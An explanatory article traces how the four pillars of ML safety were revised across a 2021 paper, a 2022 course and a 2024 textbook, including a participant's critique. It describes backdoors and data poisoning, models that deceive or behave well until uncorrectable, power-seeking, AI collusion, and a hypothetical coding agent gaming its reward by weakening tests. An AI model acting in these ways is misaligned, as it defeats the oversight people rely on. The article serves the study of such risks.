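# How the four pillars of machine learning safety were revised in courses and a textbook after 2021

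## The four pillars of ML safety in 2021

Machine learning (ML) safety is the branch of machine learning research concerned with preventing harm from systems that learn from data, such as image classifiers, chatbots and driving software. In September 2021 four researchers proposed dividing it into four problem areas, or pillars: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (which at first had another name). Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the proposal, taught the scheme in a course in 2022 and included it in a textbook in 2024. Along the way he added concepts, renamed some, moved some between pillars and dropped others. In the textbook, the four pillars fill one of eight chapters.

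Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues proposed the four pillars in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt were at UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. They expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers and chose problems on which those researchers could start experiments within a few years. Hendrycks was franker about the audience in a later post, part of a co-written sequence on "Pragmatic AI Safety". He wrote that many academics "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently curtails its future. Hendrycks and his colleagues did address the subject in the paper's appendix, where they scored each problem's importance by the catastrophes that progress on it could avert and gave the top score to problems that bear on the "more plausible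 permanent" ones.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defined ML safety as ML research meant to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on "long-tail" risks, the rare events at the far end of a distribution. It covered only cases where greater capabilities could be expected to make systems less safe, or where a problem seemed likely to get harder during the decade. Without some limit, nearly any improvement would count as safety research, since a more accurate medical classifier also hurts fewer patients.

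Their case for starting early drew on older engineering. A report for the US Department of Defense put about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development, and the internet, which its designers built without security in mind, still needs patching decades later. Nor did they expect the habits of software engineering to carry over. A programmer can read ordinary code, isolate a fault and fix it with a short patch, whereas the behaviour of a neural network comes from millions of learned numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can easily read. (They also doubted that market competition would produce safe models unaided.)

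An earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), listed five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. Steinhardt and Schulman worked on both papers. The 2021 list keeps some of that material, mainly under robustness and alignment, and also covers deliberate attacks, abilities that nobody knew a model had, and the institutions that run the models.

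### Robustness

Robustness research aims at systems that endure extreme, unusual or adversarial events. The paper puts two problems here: rare events and adversaries.

Stop signs show why rare events are hard to handle. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED board. A driver should ignore some stop signs, such as one on a shirt, on the side of a bus or on an open gate, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but there is no obvious end to them, and a mistake on any one can kill someone. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that driving models still failed on such cases after training on petabytes of road data. They also thought human-level performance was too low a standard, because whole societies had coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. They suggested testing models in harsher environments, including simulated ones,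 and studying what they called competent errors, such as when a digital assistant can book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong city.

With adversaries, somebody is looking for the rare case on purpose. Most research at the time used one formulation. An attacker takes an input $x$ that the model classifies correctly and adds a change $\delta$ with

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon,$$

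where the $p$-norm measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The attack succeeds if the model misclassifies $x+\delta$. For images this means a picture that looks the same to a person and different to the network. The authors accepted the simplification as a way to make progress and warned against too much attention to it, since real attackers have no reason to respect the constraint. The writer of a malicious program does not care whether it resembles some harmless program, as long as the detector lets it through. Someone who wants to get past a copyright filter can rotate the image.

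### Monitoring

Monitoring research builds tools that help human operators identify hazards and inspect models. Its problems are of three fairly different kinds.

Anomaly detection comes first. A detector should warn an operator when an input or a pattern of use is unlike anything the system has met before, so that a person can look at it or the system can fall back on a safe default. The paper drew on the example of organisations that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which avoid catastrophe partly by taking odd signals seriously. Operators stop listening if there are too many false alarms, so a useful detector has to catch most anomalies while rarely raising a false alarm. Detectors in 2021 fell far short of this. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a preview of the paper, showed a classifier confidently assigning a class to an image that belonged to none of the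 classes it knew, and detectors for large images could not even reliably flag random noise.

Next come the model's outputs, which should give operators a fair picture of what the model knows. Part of this is calibration. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on many different days, it rains on 70% of them. In symbols, for every stated confidence $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

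A calibrated model can still be wrong often, provided that it gives low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. An operator can then tell when to override it. The other part is honesty, which the paper describes as asserting only what the model believes. Language models of the time made up fluent explanations, gave different ones when asked again, and sometimes gave worse answers than they were able to give. One proposed test was to check whether a model contradicts itself, since a model that asserts two incompatible things cannot be reporting only its beliefs.

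The last group, hidden functionality, includes backdoors, which are flaws that an adversary plants during training and can trigger later. The standard example is a face-recognition lock that works normally except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant a backdoor by posting a few poisoned images, sentences or snippets of code where a developer will scrape them for training data. Because many products build on one large model, a backdoor in that model can spread widely.

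Emergent capabilities arise without an attacker. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic without being explicitly trained on it, and users of one image generator discovered only after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request improved the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues worried most about capabilities that evade inspection. They cited simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while being monitored, and Volkswagen cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. An advanced model might similarly learn to deceive, without malice, if deception won it more human approval. To test detection tools, they suggested planting a known hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether the tools find it.

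### Alignment

In the 2021 wording, alignment research aims to create safe objectives for ML systems and have the systems pursue them safely. An objective here is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. Nobody can write human values as a formula, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. The paper's four technical problems are four ways proxies cause trouble.

Human values are hard to specify. A video site can count clicks and watch time, but it cannot easily measure whether its viewers are better off. Value learning tries to address this by training models to represent values such as wellbeing or fairness. In the preview, Hendrycks reported that language models could partly distinguish pleasant situations from unpleasant ones, but only for simple descriptions and with many mistakes.

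They are also hard to optimise. Short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, so a system that improves things step by step may settle on immediate pleasure. A system that breaks a large goal into smaller ones may end up pursuing those instead of the objective its designers wrote. Knowing about values also does not guarantee acting on them. The paper compares this to sociopaths, who can understand morality without being moved by it.

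A proxy also needs protection from whatever is optimising it. An AI agent trained to score points in a boat-racing video game learned to get a high score without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The paper calls this proxy gaming and explains it in terms of robustness. If one neural network scores outcomes and another is trained to maximise the score, the second is rewarded for finding inputs on which the first is wrong, and these are much like adversarial examples. Better proxies can also go out of date, because people's views of right and wrong change. The paper therefore proposes value clarification, meaning AI systems that help with moral philosophy, and suggests the philosophy olympiad as an early benchmark. Value clarification is one of the two problems given the paper's lowest score for tractability.

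The remaining problem is to limit side effects, which are results that neither the system nor its designers aimed for. For example, recommendation systems meant to please users by maximising clicks got many of them addicted. Possible remedies include agents that prefer reversible actions and agents that avoid changing parts of the world whose value they are unsure of. The discussion ends with one sentence saying that self-preservation and power-seeking can emerge as unintended goals.

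All this assumes that somebody has already chosen good goals, which the paper does not take for granted. Before describing the technical problems, it points out that companies will set many of the goals, that some companies have lied to customers or cut corners on safety, and that an economy devoted to increasing wealth stops tracking happiness beyond a certain income. So alignment in 2021 included both choosing a system's goals and engineering the system to follow them, two tasks that the textbook later separated.

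### Systemic safety

A model can be robust, well monitored and aligned, and still do damage because the setting around it is insecure or in turmoil. Hendrycks and colleagues defined systemic safety research as using ML to reduce such hazards. They gave two examples and said others might belong, such as tools for auditing the industry and ML that helps parties cooperate. They also called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment, but they wrote for engineers and left that work to others.

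The first example is cybersecurity. ML systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker may take over an autonomous system without touching the model. ML could also make attacks easier by giving specialist skills to people who lack them. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called for research on clearly defensive uses, such as models that detect intruders or find and patch software vulnerabilities.

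The second is institutional decision-making. Nuclear weapons are dependable, but misunderstandings between governments nearly led to catastrophe during the Cold War. Forecasting models might help leaders in a crisis by estimating the probabilities of events over the following months. Researchers could test such a model by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and asking it to predict what happened next. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called this approach speculative and raised the concern that leaders would rely on it too much or take bolder risks because of it.

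The four pillars overlap and depend on one another. Proxy gaming is an alignment problem, but its suggested remedies come from robustness and monitoring, and an anomaly detector can flag a cyberattack as well as an unusual input. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from this that safety needs work on all four. A system with good objectives may still misapply them in unfamiliar circumstances, or an attacker may compromise the software it runs on. This is a good reason to work on every pillar, but it doesn't settle which pillar a given problem belongs to, and some problems soon moved from one to another.

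### Rewording between versions

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) has five versions, dated 28 September, 30 October and 25 December 2021, and 29 April and 16 June 2022. The wording of two pillars changed across these versions, though not everywhere at once.

| Text | Alignment | Fourth pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's abstract, December 2021 | "steering ML systems" | "reducing hazards in deployment" (External Safety) |
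| Paper's abstract, June 2022 | "steering ML systems" | "reducing deployment hazards" (Systemic Safety) |
| Abstract on the listing page, June 2022 | "reducing inherent model hazards" | "reducing systemic hazards" (Systemic Safety) |

The paper itself uses the new name for the fourth pillar. The abstract on the listing page has the new definition of alignment, but the abstract in the June paper still uses "steering". Readers who cite the "2021 definition" of alignment may therefore quote either wording, depending on which abstract they use.

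The paper changed the name "external safety" to "systemic safety" but kept the contents nearly the same, with cybersecurity and decision-making as the two problems in both versions. The December version's suggestions for cybersecurity included using ML for fuzzing, which means generating unexpected inputs to programs. The June version dropped this suggestion, possibly because the paper calls for clearly defensive techniques and fuzzing can help attackers find security holes as readily as it helps defenders.

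The rewording of alignment matters more. "Steering" would cover nearly any method a developer uses to influence a model, whereas "reducing inherent model hazards" identifies the model as the source of the danger. A footnote explaining a risk equation in the December version already describes alignment as making systems "avoid creating hazards".

In the Pragmatic AI Safety post, Hendrycks defined alignment's hazards as those that result from models pursuing the wrong goals, while robustness dealt with hazards from sources other than the model. Honesty, which the paper had placed under monitoring as a help to human operators, moved to alignment. This treats a deceptive model as itself the hazard. Avoiding excess power, which the paper had covered in half a sentence, became a separate research area, as did moral decision-making. Monitoring fits the new scheme less neatly because it is still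 a kind of work rather than a source of hazards.

The scheme then developed through these documents:

- **2021:** *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the paper that set out the four pillars, with revisions until June 2022.
- **2022:** *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks's course on the scheme.
- **2023:** *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a survey that sorts the risks by their source.
- **2024:** *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the textbook in which the four pillars fill one chapter of eight.

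## The Introduction to ML Safety course of 2022

Hendrycks began turning the four pillars into a course while he and his co-authors were still revising the 2021 paper. He worked on *Introduction to ML Safety* for eight months at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs, and seven people helped with the design. In the center's *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, posted on 6 August 2022, he and two colleagues wrote that AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by Richard Ngo, already gave newcomers a good conceptual overview. But they thought nobody had made a course on the empirical side of the field, where researchers train models and measure what they do, or one with the lectures and assignments of an ordinary university course. They also thought most existing material assumed readers who were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, and they didn't want to assume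 that of ML researchers.

### Students and format

The course is for ML researchers and undergraduates who want to start working on safety. It covers only areas that already have an empirical ML component, so it leaves out purely mathematical or philosophical research.

The repository page for the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety* lists a solid background in machine learning and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) as a prerequisite. It refers people without one to lectures from MIT, Michigan and New York University. Anyone can work through the course alone because the recorded lectures, slides, readings, written questions and coding assignments are free online.

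Undergraduates were the first to take the course, and they needed no background in ML. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* described a planned nine-week summer programme of 30 to 40 hours a week, with a $4,500 stipend. Students would spend five weeks on machine learning and deep learning, three on Hendrycks's material and one on a project. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme and had helped design the course, reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that the programme admitted just over 100 of more than 450 applicants and that 63 graduated. Of the graduates, 44 said it had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think the problem was less important.

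Graduates also rated the safety course highly, but their ratings are weak evidence about it. Only graduates answered the survey, and they had to do so to get their final stipend. Deep learning also took so much of their time that they spent about two weeks on safety instead of three. The survey also couldn't show how working ML researchers, the other half of the intended audience, would respond to the material. Woodside wished he had included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk.

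Later runs of the course required much less work. The Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* offered an abridged eight-week version in autumn 2022 to students who already knew deep learning. The center advertised the spring 2023 run at five hours a week with a $500 stipend. Students in that run did the readings and homework and met weekly with a teaching assistant.

### The seven sections

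| Section | Lectures | Change from the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | New |
| Hazard Analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans | New |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | Same two problems |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans; detecting emergent behaviour | Loses honesty, gains transparency and the detection of proxy gaming |
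| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion; machine ethics | Reorganised |
| Systemic Safety | Improved decision-making; cyberdefence; cooperative AI | Gains cooperative AI |
| Additional Existential Risk Discussion | Overview; possible hazards; safety–capabilities balance; human–AI coevolution; review | New |

The course keeps all four pillars intact, with the same names and in the same order. The hazard analysis section now comes before them and teaches general ideas from safety engineering. Hendrycks and his colleagues were unsure how closely AI safety resembles making cars, planes or ordinary software safe, so they chose ideas that had worked across many industries, including some that face hostile adversaries. The section was called "Risk Management Background" in the plan for the summer programme and "Safety Engineering" in the course's *Schedule* by early 2023.

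The course also gave the pillars a shared rationale that the main text of the 2021 paper lacked. According to *Summary of ML Safety Course*, alignment reduces hazards, monitoring reduces exposure to them, and robustness reduces vulnerability to them. Systemic safety lowers risk more generally.

The section after the pillars covers existential risk. One lecture describes possible routes to catastrophe, including AI weapons, overly persuasive AI, the permanent entrenchment of flawed values, and the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until people can no longer correct it. Another covers "capabilities externalities", Hendrycks's term for the ways safety research can make models more capable as a side effect. He wanted researchers to keep these small because safety work that mainly speeds up AI development may leave everyone worse off. By early 2023, a lecture on natural selection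 among AI systems had replaced a planned one on the coevolution of humans and AI.

### Changes inside the pillars

Robustness hardly changed. Monitoring gained a lecture on transparency, the effort to understand a model's inner workings, which the 2021 paper had not listed as a separate problem. Part of proxy gaming also moved to monitoring from alignment, where the 2021 paper had put it. In "Open Problems in AI X-Risk", the Pragmatic AI Safety post that accompanies the course, Hendrycks doubted that proxy gaming was a separate area. It looked to him like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of emergent behaviour, applied to systems that take many actions in sequence.

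The alignment pillar changed most. The course replaced the paper's four problems with proxies with three properties that a safe model should have: honesty, an aversion to power and an understanding of ethics. Value learning and value clarification became topics in the machine ethics lecture. Side effects were no longer a separate problem, though the optional readings on machine ethics in a later run included papers on avoiding them. One remedy is to train models to keep their options open so that they avoid irreversible actions, but the companion post cautions that this is rather like seeking power.

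The course moved honesty from monitoring to alignment and separated it from truthfulness. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had treated the two together. In the course, a model is honest if its outputs reflect its internal representations and truthful if its outputs are true, so a model that has learned a common misconception can be honest and still be wrong. Hendrycks preferred honesty as a research target because it has smaller capabilities externalities, whereas making a model more truthful usually includes making it more accurate, which is a general capability. In a footnote to the companion post, he conceded that detecting lies fits better under monitoring and that he had put all the honesty work under alignment for simplicity.

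Power aversion means research on models that avoid gaining more power than they need. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system has reason to acquire it, and its owners may be happy to let it. One approach Hendrycks described is to have another model predict how much power a task requires, and to penalise the agent for seeking more. He also noted the objection that no military would want such a limit without international coordination. The course announced a lecture on power aversion, but in August 2022 Hendrycks and his colleagues postponed it until the autumn because there was so little empirical research to teach. The topic barely met the course's own rule about empirical work. The *Schedule* of early 2023 had slides for the lecture but no recording.

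In systemic safety, the lecture on cyberdefence still included fuzzing, which the June 2022 version of the paper had dropped from its suggestions. The main addition was cooperative AI. In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors had said only that using ML to help cooperation "may emerge as a research area". The argument for it is that in a world with many AI systems, even if each were perfectly aligned with its owner, the owners could still end up in a conflict that none of them wanted. Cooperating systems might also restrain a power-seeking one if they were stronger together than it was.

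Cooperative AI carries a risk of collusion, since systems that cooperate well with one another might do so against people. Hendrycks proposed looking for dispositions that help cooperation without helping collusion, such as a disposition to help strangers, because colluders favour a closed group. He gave cooperative AI the lowest of three marks for tractability.

### The companion post

"Open Problems in AI X-Risk" covers nearly the same areas as the course and justifies each by appeal to existential risk. Hendrycks thought much of the 2021 paper's academic audience would have resisted that argument. For each area, the post describes the problem, the motivation and current work. It then rates the area's importance, neglectedness and tractability, assesses how far the research would advance capabilities, and lists criticisms, some quite harsh. Students in later runs of the course read the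 relevant parts alongside the lectures on robustness, monitoring and alignment.

The research problems often stay the same while the reason for working on them changes. The 2021 paper treated backdoors as a security flaw. The companion post treats them as practice for the treacherous turn, because a model with a backdoor also behaves well until some condition is met. The post also gives a new reason to study attacks on image classifiers, which are stronger than the known attacks on text models and so give a better idea of what a powerful optimiser could do to a learned model of human values.

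Having two reasons to build a backdoor detector let people who disagreed about existential risk work on the same problems, but the two reasons needn't justify equal effort. A detector for human-made backdoors is enough if backdoors matter mainly as a security flaw. If they matter mainly as practice for detecting deceptive models, the detector's value depends on whether a deceptive model would resemble a poisoned one, and one of the criticisms listed in the post is that it might not.

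The post's ratings don't help much in choosing between areas, because nine of the twelve get the top mark for importance and none gets the lowest. Some marks are also open to dispute. Hendrycks gave cooperative AI the highest mark for neglectedness, but a commenter pointed out that in 2020 alone Google Scholar indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. Much of that work may have little to do with preventing catastrophe, but Hendrycks doesn't say in the post how much of it he had counted.

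### A participant's objections

About a month after the announcement, an oil and gas engineer with no work experience in ML, writing as zeshen, reviewed the course in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* (2022). The engineer liked the course's systematic approach and its use of several imperfect safeguards at once. The review also makes complaints, which the engineer asked readers to treat as ways a participant might misunderstand the course. Woodside's replies appear in italics next to many of them.

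The broadest complaint is that the pillars seem fuzzy, especially robustness and alignment. On this view, a model whose goals carry over intact from training to deployment should count as aligned, unless its goals were wrong to begin with, in which case the problem seems to be one of setting goals. Woodside didn't answer this objection. A commenter on the review suggested that the course needed to distinguish a model whose skills fail in a new setting from one whose goals do.

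In an example from the review, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still ran to the corner. It was good at navigating mazes but had learned the wrong goal. The course defines alignment problems as those in which models pursue wrong goals, so this is one of them. The 2021 paper had put very similar failures under robustness, as "competent errors". When a reader of the course announcement proposed adding a paper on this phenomenon, known as goal misgeneralisation, the organisers put it under monitoring for the time being and said it probably belonged in a forthcoming lecture. This overlap between the pillars does little harm to a student looking for a project, but it makes them a poor checklist for finding gaps.

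The complaint about monitoring is weaker. According to the review, monitoring identifies hazards after deployment and so can't prevent a dangerous model from being deployed. Woodside replied, at a related point about accident models, that an anomaly detector can recognise a situation in which a system would be dangerous to use and stop people from using it there. Developers can also scan a model for backdoors before they release it. (In the discussion of accident models, the engineer calls monitoring a preventive measure after all.)

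Several objections concern capabilities. Making an image classifier robust to attack looked to zeshen much like making it a better classifier. Woodside answered that the two are anticorrelated, since robust models tend to be less accurate, though he allowed that anomaly detection is "a bit more correlated" with general capabilities. He was right about images, but according to the companion post, training text models on adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve them generally. The review raises the same objection to calibration. Woodside did not answer it, but the post does, noting that many calibration methods adjust only a finished model's stated confidence and leave its accuracy unchanged.

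The engineer doubted that rotating pictures to train image classifiers would help align a future general AI. Woodside agreed, claiming only that such work can give insight into what general robustness requires. Researchers often train an anomaly detector on examples they label as anomalous, and zeshen wondered what use this would be once nobody could say in advance what counts as normal. Woodside replied that such a detector can also catch anomalies unlike those it trained on. This shows that detectors can generalise somewhat, but not that they would do so in systems far more capable than image classifiers.

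Another question in the review is what poisoned data has to do with deception. Woodside replied that poisoning is one way to make a model do a particular thing in a very particular situation, which is "perhaps similar" to a treacherous turn, so methods for detecting one might help with the other. This is a reasonable case for trying those methods, but it doesn't settle whether the two are similar.

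Woodside gave a better answer about proxy gaming. The course proposes detecting it by comparing a model's behaviour with that of a trusted model. This puzzled zeshen, since a model that games its proxy is doing exactly what its designers told it to do, and the detector would only measure how badly they had specified the goal. Woodside asked the reader to imagine an expensive proxy, such as asking a large group of people what they think, and a cheap one, a learned model that predicts their answers. A detector that noticed the two diverging, without anyone having to ask the people again, would be very useful, because someone still has to find the fault even if it lies in the goal.

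The engineer's other main criticism was of systemic safety, and he asked how better cyberdefence helps to align AI with human values. In answer, Woodside described a responsible developer whose models are stolen by someone who then uses them irresponsibly. Elsewhere he pointed out that keeping attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models is a safeguard in its own right. This answers the question well for the security of AI developers, but less well for the rest of the lecture, which covers topics such as detecting malicious programs in general. The companion post includes the criticism that better security in general isn't useful for aligning AI.

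Woodside didn't respond to zeshen's objections about forecasting and cooperative AI. zeshen found the forecasting lecture much like the one on calibration and couldn't see how better forecasts would make ML safer. As in 2021, the hope was that better forecasts would help leaders avoid rash decisions in a crisis, but according to zeshen the lecture hardly develops this idea. zeshen also doubted that AI would solve problems in game theory any better than economists do. This objection mostly misses the point, since the companion post is about building systems disposed to cooperate, and zeshen also wrote that the lecture seemed relevant to failures involving many AI systems.

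Much of this comes from a disagreement about what the field is for. In the review, zeshen wrote that ML safety "mostly boils down to one thing", models whose goals fail to carry over to new situations, and called solving this "the hard problem". On that view, cyberdefence and forecasting do seem remote. Woodside rejected the framing and said that there are many hard problems, which people need to work on iteratively. If he is right, a problem can belong in the course even if it has nothing to do with a model's goals. But then the course needs another criterion for leaving topics out, and its rule about empirical research excludes only those that nobody can yet study by experiment.

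Woodside conceded more on existential risk. The engineer had hoped for concrete accounts of how current systems could lead to a catastrophe but found mostly broad arguments and the opinions of famous people. Woodside replied that the section was incomplete and should be finished by the end of the autumn. A commenter defended the light treatment, saying the course also had to serve people who cared only about the technical content and might leave if it pushed the subject on them. In that case, zeshen answered, it would be better to remove the chapter entirely.

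## Safety engineering and accident models

The course's three lectures on hazard analysis became "Safety Engineering", a 62-page chapter of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Safety engineers study how accidents happen in all kinds of systems and how to prevent them, and Hendrycks treats AI safety as a special case of this work. As in the course, he uses the discipline's general tools instead of copying the safety measures of any one technology.

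Hendrycks aims to make catastrophic risks negligible, and gives as an example a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century. Some researchers speak of "solving the alignment problem", which suggests that a perfect solution could bring the risk to zero. He thinks this is probably impossible, and that people who look for such a solution may neglect measures that would greatly reduce the risk.

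### The risk equation

The simplest measure of risk multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity and adds up the results for every hazard. The disaster risk equation has two more factors:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{h} P(h) \times \text{severity}(h) \times \text{exposure}(h) \times \text{vulnerability}(h)$$

Hendrycks explains the factors in the risk equation with the example of a wet floor. The probability of a fall depends on how slippery the floor is, and the severity on how hard it is. Exposure depends on how many people walk across the floor and how long it stays wet, and vulnerability on how brittle people's bones are. He doesn't present the equation as rigorous mathematics. He uses it to show that lowering any factor lowers the risk and that reducing one to zero removes it, so a shark poses no risk if nobody goes into the water.

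The course used a shorter version, which combines probability and severity into a single factor, the hazard. It paired each factor with a pillar. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave the same pairings, and the textbook keeps them but replaces "alignment" with "control".

| Factor | Pillar | The textbook's remedies for proxy gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Alignment (2022), control (2024) | Give the AI a better goal; limit its power |
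| Exposure | Monitoring | Flag signs of gaming early |
| Vulnerability | Robustness | Improve the proxy; make the AI harder to fool; depend less on AI |

Hendrycks and Mazeika held that systemic safety, which has no factor of its own, lowers all three. In the textbook, it deals with the AI's surroundings, for example through information security that keeps criminals from obtaining an autonomous weapon.

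In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, zeshen found two of the pairings hard to follow, exposure with monitoring and vulnerability with robustness. Exposure to a hazard means contact with it, whereas monitoring "exposes" a hazard only by bringing it to light. Vulnerability makes the consequences of an accident worse, which didn't seem to zeshen to be what robustness was about.

The objection to pairing robustness with vulnerability is sound. In the wet-floor example, the person who falls is vulnerable, but in the pairing, the AI is vulnerable because an attacker might fool it. A driving system that resists attacks will crash less often, but its passengers are no safer when it does crash. Of the textbook's remedies in the last row, only depending less on AI clearly makes people less vulnerable. Monitoring fits better because an anomaly detector can keep people away from a hazard if somebody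 acts on its warning. In the textbook, Hendrycks says only that the research areas can be viewed as "inspired by" the equation, and the equation supports little more than that. It gives a reason to work on several pillars at once, but it can't be used to calculate how much effort each one deserves.

A common extension divides the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI, which makes the risk infinite. This conveys how bad such an event would be, but it is useless for comparing safeguards, because the risk stays infinite even if a safeguard makes the event a thousand times less likely. That comparison has to use the probability alone.

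### Nines of reliability

Engineers often express small probabilities of failure as "nines of reliability". If a system succeeds with probability $p$, it has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines. A system that makes 90% of its decisions correctly has one nine, and on average its first mistake comes at the tenth decision. At 99.9% it has three nines, and the first mistake comes on average at the thousandth. Each further nine makes the expected time before failure ten times longer. An improvement from 99% to 99.99% therefore multiplies it by 100, while one from 40% to 80%, which looks much larger, only triples it.

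The chance of at least one mistake rises quickly with use. If a self-driving car gets each decision right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, that chance is about 1% on a journey of ten decisions and 63% on a journey of 1,000. The number of nines in a reliability figure also doesn't measure how severe the mistakes are. A game-playing program and a car can have the same number of nines, but the car is much more dangerous.

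Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the idea to existential catastrophe. If the chance of such a catastrophe is constant in every period, each added nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average, so the benefits don't shrink as they would for an ordinary product. The textbook's example of a 0.01% chance per century is four nines, which on the same assumption gives an average wait of about a million years. But a constant chance is a strong assumption for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

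### Safe design principles

Hendrycks and Mazeika listed seven principles for designing safer systems. The textbook has eight. It adds antifragility and negative feedback, and it takes loose coupling off the list, though Hendrycks still recommends it at the end of the chapter. (In a loosely coupled system there is enough slack that one failure doesn't rapidly set off others.)

| Principle | Meaning | An application to AI from the textbook |
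|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Backups for every critical function | A "moral parliament" in which several ethical theories vote |
| Separation of duties | Nobody controls the whole system alone | Several specialised models instead of a general one |
| Least privilege | Only as much access as a task needs | No needless internet connection or administrator rights |
| Fail-safes | A system that stays safe when it fails | A model that stops when its confidence drops too low |
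| Antifragility | A system that gets stronger after failures | A model that keeps learning while in use |
| Negative feedback | Changes that trigger their own correction | Disconnecting an AI that becomes too powerful |
| Transparency | Operators who know enough to use the system safely | Research on how models reach decisions |
| Defence in depth | Several layers of protection | Training, monitoring and staged release together |

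Some of these principles conflict. Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept learning from Twitter users after its release in 2016, as an antifragile system should, but it began posting racist and sexist remarks and the company had to take it offline within 16 hours. Backups can also make a system harder to understand, and two monitoring systems may give an operator contradictory instructions. The moral parliament is an odd example of redundancy because its theories are included for their disagreements, whereas a spare brake does the same job as the main one.

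### Models of component failure

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen, which engineers use to decide where to intervene. The course taught three that focus on failures of individual parts: failure modes and effects analysis, the Swiss cheese model and the bow tie model. The textbook leaves out the first and adds fault tree analysis.

One example can illustrate all of them. Suppose a software company uses an AI coding agent that was rewarded during training when its code passed automated tests. The agent might game this proxy by weakening a test. Faulty code could then reach customers and leak their data.

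In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part could fail and rate each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They commonly use scales from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings to get a priority score. Code that won't run might rate 2 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 1 for difficulty of detection, giving a score of 16. A weakened test might rate 8, 3 and 9, giving 216, so it takes priority even though it happens less often. The ratings are judgements, so a small difference between two scores means little.

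In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese whose holes are its weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. A company using the model would list its safeguards, look for ways past each one, and check whether any single change could get past them all. It could then add another safeguard or reduce the weaknesses in the existing ones.

In the textbook's example, there are three safeguards. Developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, give it an "artificial conscience" that steers it away from harming people, and set other AIs to watch it. Each stops about 90% of failures. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

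$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand, which is three nines.

Most of that protection comes from the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that some cases, a fraction $c$ of the total, defeat all three safeguards for the same reason, and that on the remaining cases each safeguard fails independently with probability $q$. Each still fails a tenth of the time overall, so

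$$c + (1-c)\,q = 0.1, \qquad P(\text{all three fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^3.$$

If $c$ is only 1%, then $q$ is about 0.091 and almost eleven cases in a thousand get through. This is more than ten times as many as before, even though each safeguard would perform just as well when tested alone. If the failures coincide completely, a hundred in a thousand get through and two of the safeguards add no protection.

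This matters in practice because both OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeal to defence in depth, as Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to accept worse performance for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't give a value for $c$, but they cite an experiment in which three standard training techniques together failed to remove a backdoor from a language model.

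They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often. For example, with the numbers above and $c$ at 1%, a fourth safeguard that stops 90% of failures but shares the common weakness still lets about ten cases in a thousand through. One that stops only half of failures but fails independently of the others lets about five through.

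A bow tie diagram has an unwanted event at its centre, measures that prevent it on the left, and measures that limit the damage on the right. For the coding agent, the event might be that it weakens a test. The left side could then include denying the agent permission to edit tests. The right side could include having a reviewer compare the tests with an earlier version, releasing to a few customers at a time, and keeping a quick way to undo a change. In the textbook's diagram for proxy gaming, limits on an AI's power are on the left and anomaly detection is on the right.

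The engineer zeshen, who was already familiar with bow tie diagrams, thought monitoring belonged on the left side, because an alarm that detects a wet floor helps prevent falls but doesn't make them less harmful. zeshen added that nothing meaningful could go on the right side for an existential catastrophe, since nobody could recover from it.

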